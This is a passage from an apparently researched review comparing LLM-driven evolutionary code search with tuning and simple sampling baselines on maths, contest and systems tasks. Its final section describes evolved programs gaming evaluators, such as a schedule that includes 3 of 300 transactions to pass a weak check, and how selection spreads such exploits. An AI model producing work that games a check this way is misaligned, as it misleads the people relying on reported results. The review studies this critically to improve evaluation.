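0.521 − 0.886 = −0.365.

The search had already found a structure that could score at least 0.886, and it never found the constants to go with it.

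These scores can't be triangle areas, since the best areas for this problem are far smaller. *GigaEvo* (2025), a paper on another open framework, gives AlphaEvolve's result as 0.0365. It also reports an almost identical arrangement and suggests that further tuning of the annealing parameters could remove the small remaining difference. The EvoTrace score is probably a fraction of AlphaEvolve's area, though the EvoTrace paper doesn't confirm this. If so, the smallest triangle's area grew from about 0.019 to 0.032. The run had ended far from the record, so tuning had more room than usual to help.

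### How far the tuning result goes

Evolution had already supplied the structure of every program in this experiment, so the result applies only to the later part of a run and can't show that tuning could replace the whole search. Testing that would require tuning the constants in the starting program. If the starting program scored 2, tuning could raise its score to at most 5, and the evolved program scored 10, then tuning alone could account for at most 3 of the 8 points gained.

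The comparison is also uneven because it sets a tuned intermediate program against an untuned final one. Tuning might improve the final program too. If the final program then outperformed the tuned intermediate one, the later structural changes were worthwhile, and poor constants had hidden their value.

Some of the gains might come from extra computation. EvoReplay's prompt allows a restart count to grow tenfold and an iteration budget fivefold, so a tuned program may search for longer within the evaluator's time limit. Some might also come from luck, because many of these programs make random choices and the reported result is the best of 24 attempts. Running the original program unchanged 24 times would show how large the effect of luck is.

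Even so, the result is useful for mathematical tasks, where one model call and 24 evaluations often did as well as the rest of a run. A typical run makes about 134 model calls. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend reporting the tuning ceiling next to the headline score. One reason is that two frameworks can find similar algorithms but get different scores just because their programs expose different constants. The researchers leave the contest problems for later work.

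### Repeating the breakthroughs

If a record depends on a lucky choice of constants, the same prompt should rarely reproduce it. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this on 36 events they call breakthroughs, sending each saved prompt to a model ten times. The new programs nearly always ran and passed the evaluator's checks but were almost never identical to the original. The median replay reached 0.76 of the original score. The researchers conclude that the score gain is broadly reproducible even though the specific program is not.

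The 0.76 figure only weakly supports that conclusion, because it is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. In the AdaEvolve run on circle packing, for example, a replay with 76% of the first SLSQP program's score would reach only 1.98, far below the parent's 2.5414 and also below the run's first proposal. The share of replays that beat the parent would be more informative.

Some decline is expected, since a record is one of the best draws of the run. The cases also vary a lot. Replays of one circle-packing improvement almost exactly matched the original score, while half the replays of another circle-packing edit failed in the evaluator. Two of the four printed cases have "neutral" and "regress" in their names, so the 36 events may not all have been records.

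Two long programs can implement the same algorithm and differ only in a variable name, so the lack of identical programs is weak evidence that the algorithms differ. The software that Pelleriti and colleagues released can also repeat a prompt with the search history removed. Comparing those replays with exact replays would show how much the accumulated archive helps, which is closer to measuring what evolution contributes.

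The winning lineages are only a handful of edits long, so a final program can contain only a few structural steps. The median maths run reached its best score about 75% of the way through its budget, and the median contest run about 49%. Pelleriti and colleagues call this pattern, in which no later proposal beats the winner, "jackpot-then-flat". Nobody can tell during a stall whether a better program is coming, but a long stall is a sensible point to try a numerical tuner.

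### Classical tuners against language models

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for tuning the training of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. Each method had 24 hours of GPU training time, with three repetitions. The score is prediction error on unseen text in bits per byte, so lower is better. The default settings scored about 0.991.

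The main classical methods were TPE, which learns where good settings tend to lie, and CMA-ES, which samples settings from a normal distribution and shifts and reshapes it towards better results. Both methods and one language-model agent could change only the same 14 settings, while another agent could edit the training code freely.

| Method | Mean best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |
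| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, editing code | 0.9814 |
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |

TPE, which only tuned 14 numbers, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the code. Their means differ by 0.0002, while the standard deviations are 0.0019 and 0.0027.

The agent with the fixed list did worse than random choice. Its average step from one trial to the next was about a tenth as large as that of CMA-ES. These small steps resemble the changes in EvoTrace to the fifth decimal place of a cooling rate. In Centaur, which performed best, CMA-ES proposes the settings, and on 30% of the trials a language model receives the optimiser's internal state and can override the proposal.

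This experiment is only indirect evidence about evolutionary coding agents. Ferreira and colleagues left out AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, and the time budget excludes the language model's running time.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) makes a closer comparison. It examines programs that FunSearch evolved with Codey, an early Google model, to pack items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. In one version of the problem, each bin holds 150 units and item sizes range from 20 to 100.

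The evolved program for this version is a list of 11 conditions, but two thresholds determine its behaviour. It puts an item in a bin if at most 7 units would then be free. Otherwise, it looks for a bin that would have more than 21 units left. The gap between the thresholds makes sense because no item is smaller than 20 units, so a space of 15 units, for example, could never be filled.

Herrmann and Pallez wrote this as a general rule with two constants, a and b, and tuned them. With a = 5 and b = 24, the rule beat the evolved program by 0.71% on average. On a second distribution of item sizes, a variant of the rule beat FunSearch's program by 0.12%. All their experiments, including the tuning, can run in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed millions of samples.

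The two researchers conclude that the language model contributed empirical optimisation, not a new concept. That seems right for the second program, whose threshold of about 21 appears nowhere in its code. It is less convincing for the first, where both thresholds are visible and express the useful idea. The simple rule also came from studying the evolved programs, and the researchers accept that knowing the standard method could be beaten may have helped. Evolution found a good principle here, but the code was cluttered and its constants could be improved.

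On circle packing, a general-purpose solver can beat AlphaEvolve's result without program search. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, wrote down the inequalities for 32 circles, added one about their total area, and gave the problem to standard optimisation software. The result was 2.93957, against 2.93794 for AlphaEvolve. The margin is tiny, but the solvers needed no packing-specific algorithm. They did have an advantage, because circle packing, unlike most software tasks, can be written entirely in linear and quadratic formulas.

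### Tuning each structure before judging it

The usual evolutionary loop scores a new algorithm with whatever constants the model happened to guess. Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, shows how this can discard the better structure. Let L(s) be the score that a structure loses through its guessed constants, so that its observed score is ceiling(s) − L(s). If structure A has a higher ceiling than B, the search still prefers B whenever

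L(A) − L(B) > ceiling(A) − ceiling(B).

This happened in Cleanup, a simulated game in which agents choose between gathering apples and cleaning a shared river. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, one policy had the worst score of the proposals with its guessed constants (−0.10) and the best after tuning (0.582). The search without a tuner kept a different policy, which scored 0.34 untuned and could apparently reach at most 0.480 with tuning. If so, that search fell about 0.24 short of the best tuned policy, with 0.14 due to poor constants and 0.10 due to choosing the wrong structure.

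Gallego's remedy is to have the model write the code's structure with gaps for the numbers, which CMA-ES fills before the search compares scores. The results below cover Cleanup and two cloud-computing tasks. In one of the cloud tasks, Can't Be Late, the program must schedule work on cheap machines that the provider may take back before the deadline.

| Task | Model alone | Tuning a fixed program | Model plus tuner |
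|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (cost, lower is better) | $213 | $317 | $169 |
| Can't Be Late (cost, lower is better) | $126.9 | $124.4 | $120.5 |
| Cleanup (welfare, higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Whether a new structure or better-tuned constants matter more depends on the task. On Cloudcast, a better routing structure mattered most, since no tuning of the hand-designed one came close to the model's version. On Can't Be Late, tuning the existing program slightly beat the model's new ones.

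The combined method had a much larger evaluation budget. Each method that used the model made only three proposals, but the tuner could spend 100 more evaluations on each proposal. The tuner's advantage also shrank from roughly 10–20% to 5–10% when GEPA replaced the simple outer search.

Tuners have been used inside the loop since at least 2024, when *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* tried this on bin packing with GPT-4o. More recently, in *InterEvolve* (2026), a language model writes reward programs for humanoid robots, and CMA-ES tunes each valid program before the system compares it with the current best.

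### Clear changes of structure

Some gains clearly come from more than tuning. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. The largest gain in one campaign came when the model identified that a good code kept two variables separate and turned this into a general strategy, which it labeled "Pure-Axis". The resulting program was five edits from the starting program.

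A genetic algorithm without a language model beat the language model's search by 47% on the total amount of information the codes could hold, using 14,000 evaluations instead of 213,000. The language model's search did better on a combined measure that includes protection against errors. Its best verified value was 12.0, while the genetic algorithm's was at most 4.0. But the genetic algorithm received no feedback on error protection, so the comparison doesn't settle how much the model's ideas contributed.

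Compiler design provides a stronger case. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Pro to write inlining rules for the LLVM compiler. Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code, which often makes a program larger. The search started from a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, without a separate tuner, the evolved rule made the compiled program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did.

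The evolved rule works on a different principle from LLVM's cautious approach to inlining. It aggressively inlines functions that a program calls only once. This removes both the call and the original function, so the program can shrink. The evolved rule has 143 lines of code, while the hand-written one has 2,115.

Tuning sped up the search for such a rule. When Chen and colleagues added Vizier, Google's automatic tuner, the search took about five hours to pass a 5% reduction. The share of invalid programs fell from over 65% to 13%, largely because the tuner tries many settings of code that already compiles.

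The tuner helped less when the goal was faster compiled programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro again started from a rule that never inlines, and the compiled programs levelled off at 2.4% slower than with LLVM's rule, even though the tuner tried 40 settings in every iteration. Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat LLVM's rule in 100 iterations from that starting point. It succeeded only when it started from the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had evolved.

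## Does evolution beat asking the model for many separate programs?

Evolution may not have been necessary to produce a new algorithm such as Magellan's inlining rule. The model might have written an equally good program if someone had asked it many times. Independent sampling tests this.

In the 2026 comparisons, evolution usually beats asking the model for many separate programs, though often by only a few per cent, and its lead varies with the task and the model. Several simpler methods, which revise one good program and keep no archive, match or outperform the full evolutionary frameworks.

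### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. The simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve could also use the cheaper Flash and Flash Lite.

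One simple method is independent sampling. In the other, sequential conditioned sampling, the model first writes a generation of 20 programs. For each later generation it writes 20 more, and each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully. The prompt lists their scores, but a high score doesn't make a program more likely to be picked. The process starts over after ten generations.

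| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
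| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Support for the claim in the paper's title therefore comes mainly from conditioned sampling, which Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge is a form of code evolution, since later programs build on earlier ones.

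These counts are fragile. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, the workshop version of the study, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems, twice as many as in the later paper.

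The two simple methods fall furthest behind AlphaEvolve on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many non-overlapping spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods stopped at 438. Language models often write out the sphere positions directly, at least at first, instead of extending a known arrangement, and this leaves them far from the record.

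However, that gap doesn't measure the value of evolution. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger, and it probably had more expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary framework with the same $20 budget, found only 402.

### Hints and problem formulations

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes expert advice to use circles of different sizes and place some at the corners and edges. It also mentions SLSQP, the optimiser that ended the stall in the AdaEvolve run described earlier. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published score in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to be sure the advice helped. If the prompt made no difference, the four successes would still include all three runs with the advice one time in five.

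The same advice lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct mistakes their own system tended to make. If each framework uses its own prompt, part of the difference between them may come from the prompts, so the nine-problem comparison gave every method the same minimal prompt.

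Expert prompts and starting code matter more on some problems than others. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a method that repeatedly edits the best program so far. Removing both made no difference on circle packing but substantially hurt the results on the Erdős problem.

On the sets problem, the usual starting code may even mislead the search. It searches only integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain integers in the millions. All the methods that Beck and colleagues compared on this problem reached about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A separate run reached 99% without starting code but with a note that good sets are sparse. It also used a different model and a longer time limit, so the note may account for only part of the gain.

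A person can also help by changing the problem's formulation. In the uncertainty inequality, the program looks for a function that makes a certain bound as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's formulation considers functions of the form

f(x) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x) e^(−πx²), with n = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where H₄ₙ is a standard polynomial and the program searches for good coefficients αₙ. With this formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

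Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum to n = 7 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods now reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This manual change improved the bound roughly 20 times as much as the earlier searches had.

They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm. The uncertainty inequality supports this well, but it is the only problem they made easier. On three others they restricted the search, for example by limiting every circle's radius to 0.1, and all methods got worse by similar amounts. This was expected, since a restriction can only lower the best possible score. The method can matter when the formulation stays the same. On the Heilbronn problem, conditioned sampling reached 0.0365, while independent sampling reached only 0.0334.

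### Programming contests and machine-learning competitions

On the ten ALE-Bench Lite contests, each method generated 50 programs per problem. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's diff edits may be inefficient with so few programs, or that its strictly sequential search may commit to a poor direction early. Fifty programs may also be too few for an archive to become useful.

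Machine-learning competitions gave a different result. The researchers compared both sampling methods with AIDE, an agent for such competitions that builds a tree of program versions, on ten contests from the competition site Kaggle. Each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE on six contests, and independent sampling beat it on two.

First attempts almost never ran without errors, because the task descriptions left out small details of the data. The researchers had to let both simple methods debug their programs repeatedly. In this setting, even "independent" samples needed several rounds of revision to get a score at all. (A fourth experiment, on designing agents, turned mostly on noisy scoring.)

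### Equal proposals and equal tokens

A comparison at equal numbers of programs looks fair, but an evolutionary proposal uses far more tokens than an independent sample. Suppose a proposal costs cₑ tokens on average and a sample costs cₛ. A run of N proposals then costs N × cₑ tokens, which would pay for

N × cₑ / cₛ

independent samples. A comparison at equal proposals allows sampling only N.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved and colleagues measured token use in 600 runs with gpt-5-mini. The average proposal used 22,985 tokens with OpenEvolve, 26,992 with EvoX and 33,907 with AdaEvolve. An independent sample used about 4,100 to 6,000. Proposals used more because they involve longer prompts and extra model calls. Averaged over the five tasks, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as a sample.

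With OpenEvolve, 200 proposals use about 4.6 million tokens. The same budget is enough for about 920 separate samples of 5,000 tokens each. If one program in a thousand is good enough, 200 samples have an 18% chance of including one, and 920 samples have a 60% chance.

Oved and colleagues generated 8,000 samples for each task and repeated the comparison with equal token budgets. They also removed programs that exploited the evaluator. The table gives the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score, as a range over the three frameworks. A ratio of 1.05 means evolution's best score was 5% higher. Removing the programs that exploited the evaluator cut AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling from 5.06 to 1.02.

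| Task | gpt-5-mini, equal proposals | gpt-5-mini, equal tokens | Second model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
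| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With gpt-5-mini and equal tokens, evolution beat sampling separate programs by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and framework, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues attribute these larger gains to the problem's long path of improvement, on which editing a good program keeps making it better.

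Counting tokens changed the results far less than removing the exploits did. The mean ratio fell only from 1.09 to 1.07, despite the sixfold difference in token use. At equal proposals, 11 of the 15 combinations were already within 5%. The paper calls the advantage of evolution "often an accounting artifact", but its own figures show that most of the advantages were small under either measure.

Token use matters more when researchers compare one framework with another. On the Heilbronn problem, an AdaEvolve proposal used 1.9 times as many tokens as an OpenEvolve proposal, so comparing them at equal numbers of proposals gives AdaEvolve nearly twice the computation. Comparing them at equal numbers of model calls doesn't fix this, because later calls have longer prompts.

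A small percentage lead can also mean a large difference in quality. If evolution reaches 2.63 on circle packing, just short of the best human result, a ratio of 1.04 puts sampling at about 2.53, which is an ordinary packing. On PRISM, nearly every method reaches the same score, so a ratio of 1.00 is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a harder task.

### Why the advantage may be larger

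The token comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens. Forty evolutionary runs used 194 million on average, so the comparison left out most of their later progress. By the cutoff, doubling the number of samples improved results by 0.00% on circle packing, 0.38% on PRISM, 0.44% on transaction scheduling and 1.37% on the Heilbronn problem. Evolution was still improving, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds.

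This is less convincing for Cloudcast, where doubling the samples still added 3.63%, most of evolution's 5% lead. The method also favours evolution because, for each token budget, the researchers chose the number of runs that gave the best result in hindsight, which a real user couldn't do.

The choice of model had a larger effect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's mean ratio across the three systems tasks was 1.30 when both methods used the same number of tokens. On Cloudcast, evolution's lead grew from at most 5% to more than 50%. The benefit of evolution therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

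One possible reason is that some models' first attempts leave more room for improvement. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system in which a coding agent writes each candidate and a separate controller chooses the parents. In a circle-packing run with Opus-5, the first candidate scored about 2.634, level with the best human packing. In a run with the weaker GLM-5.2, the first candidate scored about 2.36. Both runs finished at 2.636, so the search raised the score far more with the weaker model.

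On a signal-processing task, by contrast, the two models started almost level, and the stronger one gained more from the search. These are single runs, but they suggest that a good first attempt makes search less valuable mainly when its score is already close to the best possible.

Extra tokens also don't always let a simpler framework catch up. Ai and colleagues gave OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve as many tokens as EvoTrias, which allowed two to three times as many proposals. With GLM-5.2, EvoTrias still had the highest mean on circle packing and signal processing. Its lead over AdaEvolve on signal processing, 0.733 against 0.727, was about as large as the variation between runs. The experiment compared only evolutionary systems and did not test independent sampling.

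### Many short runs or a few long ones

If a user launches k evolutionary runs of t iterations each, the budget is k × t proposals. Independent sampling is close to one extreme way of dividing that budget, with a very large number of runs that each stop after one program. There are many other choices between that and a single long run.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues used 40 runs of 200 iterations for each task and framework to estimate the result of every such division. Let M₁ ≤ M₂ ≤ … ≤ M₄₀ be the best scores of the 40 runs after t iterations, in ascending order. The expected best score from k of these runs, chosen at random, is

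Σ Mᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that run i is the best of the k.

Rankings can change with k because a method's expected score in a single run is its average, while its best score over many runs depends more on its occasional excellent results. Suppose method A always scores 10, and method B scores 5 in nine runs out of ten and 15 in the other. A is better on average for a single run, with 10 against B's 6. With forty runs each, B almost certainly scores 15 at least once, so its expected best is about 14.9, while A's is still 10.

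This happened on several tasks besides Cloudcast. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one run (0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX), but EvoX led with forty (0.0352 against 0.0350). On PRISM, the three frameworks were within 0.05 points of one another with one run, but AdaEvolve led by 0.53 with forty.

The best way to divide a small budget among runs also varies. With 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. PRISM scores hardly differ, though, so the wrong division would have lowered the score only slightly.

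Oved and colleagues also conclude that the best number of iterations is often well below common practice, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one of their main examples, AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling peaked after 40 iterations, but its top program was an exploit that skipped most of the transactions. Also, when all 40 runs count, the best depth is just the iteration at which the luckiest run found its final program, which users can't know in advance.

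### Revising the best program without an archive

A full evolutionary framework differs from independent sampling in two ways. The model revises earlier programs, and the system keeps an archive from which to choose them. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests these two differences separately on all 40 ALE-Bench contests. Each method started with only the problem statement and had a budget of 600,000 Claude Sonnet 4.6 tokens per problem (about $4). The researchers fixed their main comparisons and predictions before running the experiment, and scored the final programs on hidden test cases.

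| Method | Mean contest rating | Programs tested per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 1560 | 54 |
| FlashEvolve | 1542 | 41 |
| Sequential refinement | 1458 | 36 |
| AIDE | 1429 | 47 |
| Independent sampling | 1426 | 96 |
| ShinkaEvolve (adapted version) | 1402 | 27 |

In independent refinement, the model writes a program from the problem statement, revises it over six turns, and then starts over. Each revision prompt contains the best program from that attempt and its test results. It also includes the latest revision if that revision was no improvement. Xu and colleagues' FlashEvolve usually starts later attempts from the best program found so far and tries a different algorithm when progress stalls.

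Independent refinement beat independent sampling by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158, but its lead over FlashEvolve was too small to show that it was better. An adapted version of OpenEvolve, which the researchers ran separately, scored about 200 points below both independent refinement and FlashEvolve. Revision clearly helped, but carrying the best program from one attempt to the next brought no measurable gain.

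The token counts agree well with those from Oved and colleagues. ShinkaEvolve used about 22,000 tokens per tested program, independent sampling about 6,250, and independent refinement about 11,000. Earlier programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt. ShinkaEvolve also improved less with each program it tested. With twice the tokens, it still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve.

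The test may not show ShinkaEvolve at its best. Its published contest results started from good programs that another agent had written, and an archive of 27 programs gives it little to choose from. The test also doesn't show that evolution is useless, because independent refinement is itself a small evolutionary search. It edits a parent, scores the child, keeps the better program, and restarts often.

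Beck and colleagues tested a similarly simple method called Hill Sampling. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as high. They compared this with repeatedly editing the original program, using the same number of model outputs. Hill Sampling did clearly better on circle packing with gpt-oss-20b and best on the Erdős problem with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. There was no significant difference on the sets problem.

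Its best circle packing took 14 rounds, or 7,168 model outputs, and under five hours on eight GPUs. The score of 2.63598308 beats the previous best published result only in the eighth decimal place. Beck and colleagues then tried adding other features on the Erdős problem, including older programs, a preference for unusual programs, separate subpopulations and the output from running the code, but none gave a significant advantage. They tested these additions only on that problem, so the result may not hold where a search gets stuck more easily.

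Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They compared 30 search designs across combinations of three mathematical problems and four open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline was again a greedy search, which always edited the best program so far.

No design was significantly better than the greedy baseline across the 12 combinations of model and problem. The strongest alternative chose a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best one otherwise. Its advantage was significant before correcting for the number of designs tested (p = 0.023) but not after (p = 0.68). Designs with all of OpenEvolve's main features ranked last. The comparison gave each design the same number of model outputs, so it probably didn't penalize these designs for their longer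 prompts. They might have done even worse if each design had been given the same number of tokens.

Some designs did help on particular problems, so Gupta and colleagues tried choosing among them during the search. They started 12 runs with different designs and kept the best 5 after a quarter of the budget, 2 after half and 1 after three quarters. The total cost equals five complete runs:

¼ × (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) = 5.

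This raised the average score from 84.35% with five greedy runs to 85.75%. Nearly nine tenths of the gain came from the Heilbronn problem, which again had more room for improvement than the other tasks. The Heilbronn score rose from 24.5% to 35.1% with the smallest model but fell from 56.1% to 52.4% with the next smallest.

### A solver with 680,000 lines of code

Most of these tasks require one short program, but Ai and colleagues tried EvoTrias on OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation software, which contains about 680,000 lines of C++. The agent had to improve the local search in CP-SAT, one of the OR-Tools solvers. It could change four files with 5,073 lines in total, and nothing marked which lines mattered.

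The evaluator ran each modified solver on 300 problems from the MiniZinc Challenge, an annual solver competition, and compared it with the original. A better answer scores 1 and a worse one 0. If the answers are equally good, the modified solver receives t₀ / (t₀ + t₁), where t₀ is the original's running time and t₁ its own. An unchanged solver would average 0.5, so if F is the average over all problems, the reported gain is

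(F / 0.5 − 1) × 100%.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, EvoTrias gained 13.2% after 50 iterations. This corresponds to an average of 0.566 and doesn't mean that the solver became 13.2% faster. The same agent gained 4.6% when it revised its own patch for 50 rounds without EvoTrias. In a second experiment on 60 of the problems, the gains were 16.9% with EvoTrias and 2.2% without it.

The lone agent was at an important disadvantage because it always continued from its latest working patch, even if an earlier one had scored higher. EvoTrias chose its parents by score and past results, started in four different directions and shared notes between attempts. Any of these could explain the difference in performance. Given the results from Beck, Gupta and Xu, the obvious missing comparison is with a lone agent that continues from its best patch.

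Independent sampling was tested with only four separate attempts on each set of problems. In each attempt, the agent wrote one patch without any feedback from the evaluator. The average gain was −0.1% on the 300 problems and 1.3% on the 60. The EvoTrias figures are the best of 50, and these averages don't show what the best of 50 separate attempts would achieve. Separate attempts would probably lose much of their price advantage here, since an agent has to find and read the relevant code whether it starts from the original solver or from an earlier patch.

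## How do evolved programs exploit the evaluator?

AdaEvolve's fivefold lead over independent sampling on transaction scheduling came from programs that skipped most of the transactions. The evaluator accepted them because it had no check for skipped transactions. Researchers have found similar gaps in evaluators for cloud transfers, model serving, graphics processors and mathematics.

### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

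The evaluator gives each program three workloads of 100 transactions and scores the resulting schedules as 10⁶ / (1 + makespan). In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues describe the best program that each framework found in 40 runs with gpt-5-mini:

| Framework | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 10⁶ / 228 ≈ 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
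| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 10⁶ / 47 ≈ 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program schedules one transaction from each workload and ignores the other 99. The evaluator does have a validity check, but it only confirms that the returned list is a permutation of the transaction numbers it contains. A list with a single number passes. The missing requirement would fit on one line:

```python
sorted(schedule) == list(range(100))   # every transaction, exactly once
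```

The exploit in OpenEvolve's highest-scoring program is harder to spot. The program completes two of the three workloads but drops about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third. It scores 13% higher than EvoX's complete schedule. Because this looks like an ordinary improvement, people might report it without reading the code, which they would be more likely to do after a fivefold jump.

In their later study of token budgets, Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted the transactions in their schedules. When they credited only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's ratio to independent sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs produced complete schedules, which moved it from last place on this task to a slight lead.

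### More search finds more exploits

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with an exploit of this kind. If a researcher draws k of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one exploit is

1 − [ (40 − k)(39 − k) ] / (40 × 39).

The chance that the sample includes the exploit is then 5% for one run, 15% for three, 44% for ten and 100% for all forty. The exploit scores almost five times as high as the best complete schedule, so it becomes the reported result whenever it is in the sample. A researcher who runs the search once will probably never learn that the evaluator has a flaw. Forty runs will turn up the exploit, but the researcher may mistake it for a record and publish it.

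Exploits can distort averages as well as maxima. AdaEvolve's expected score for a single run was 4,766, ahead of EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229). If its two exploiting runs each scored 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, and the exploits moved AdaEvolve from last place to first.

The 5% rate is a rough estimate, because two exploits in 40 runs are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%. Even a very low rate per proposal can make an exploit likely over a long search. If one proposal in 10,000 were an exploit, a run of 200 proposals would have a 2% chance of producing at least one, and forty such runs together would have a 55% chance.

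### How selection spreads an exploit

In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, skipping transactions, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level. The model didn't have to rediscover the exploit each time, because a child program keeps whatever code an edit doesn't change, and most edits left the exploit in place.

An exploit can spread quickly under ShinkaEvolve's ranking rule, although Oved and colleagues didn't use that framework. Suppose an archive holds 40 programs and the search picks the program at rank r as the parent with probability proportional to 1/r. A single exploit at the top is picked 23% of the time. Once copies of it fill the top ten places, one of them is picked 68% of the time. High-scoring programs also tend to appear in prompts as inspiration, so the model can copy the exploit even when another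 program is the parent.

An exploit therefore also wastes much of the remaining budget. In three runs, the upper part of the archive contained only exploits, so Oved and colleagues had to drop those runs from the corrected comparison.

They audited each run by going through its candidates in order and rerunning one only if its recorded score beat the best score that had passed the coverage check so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. If the evaluator had recorded the number of scheduled transactions for each candidate, they wouldn't have needed to rerun any.

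### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Exploiting the evaluator is usually called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in reinforcement learning, where training can make a model converge on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". Most evolutionary coding agents don't train the model, so the exploit appears in the evolved program instead of the model.

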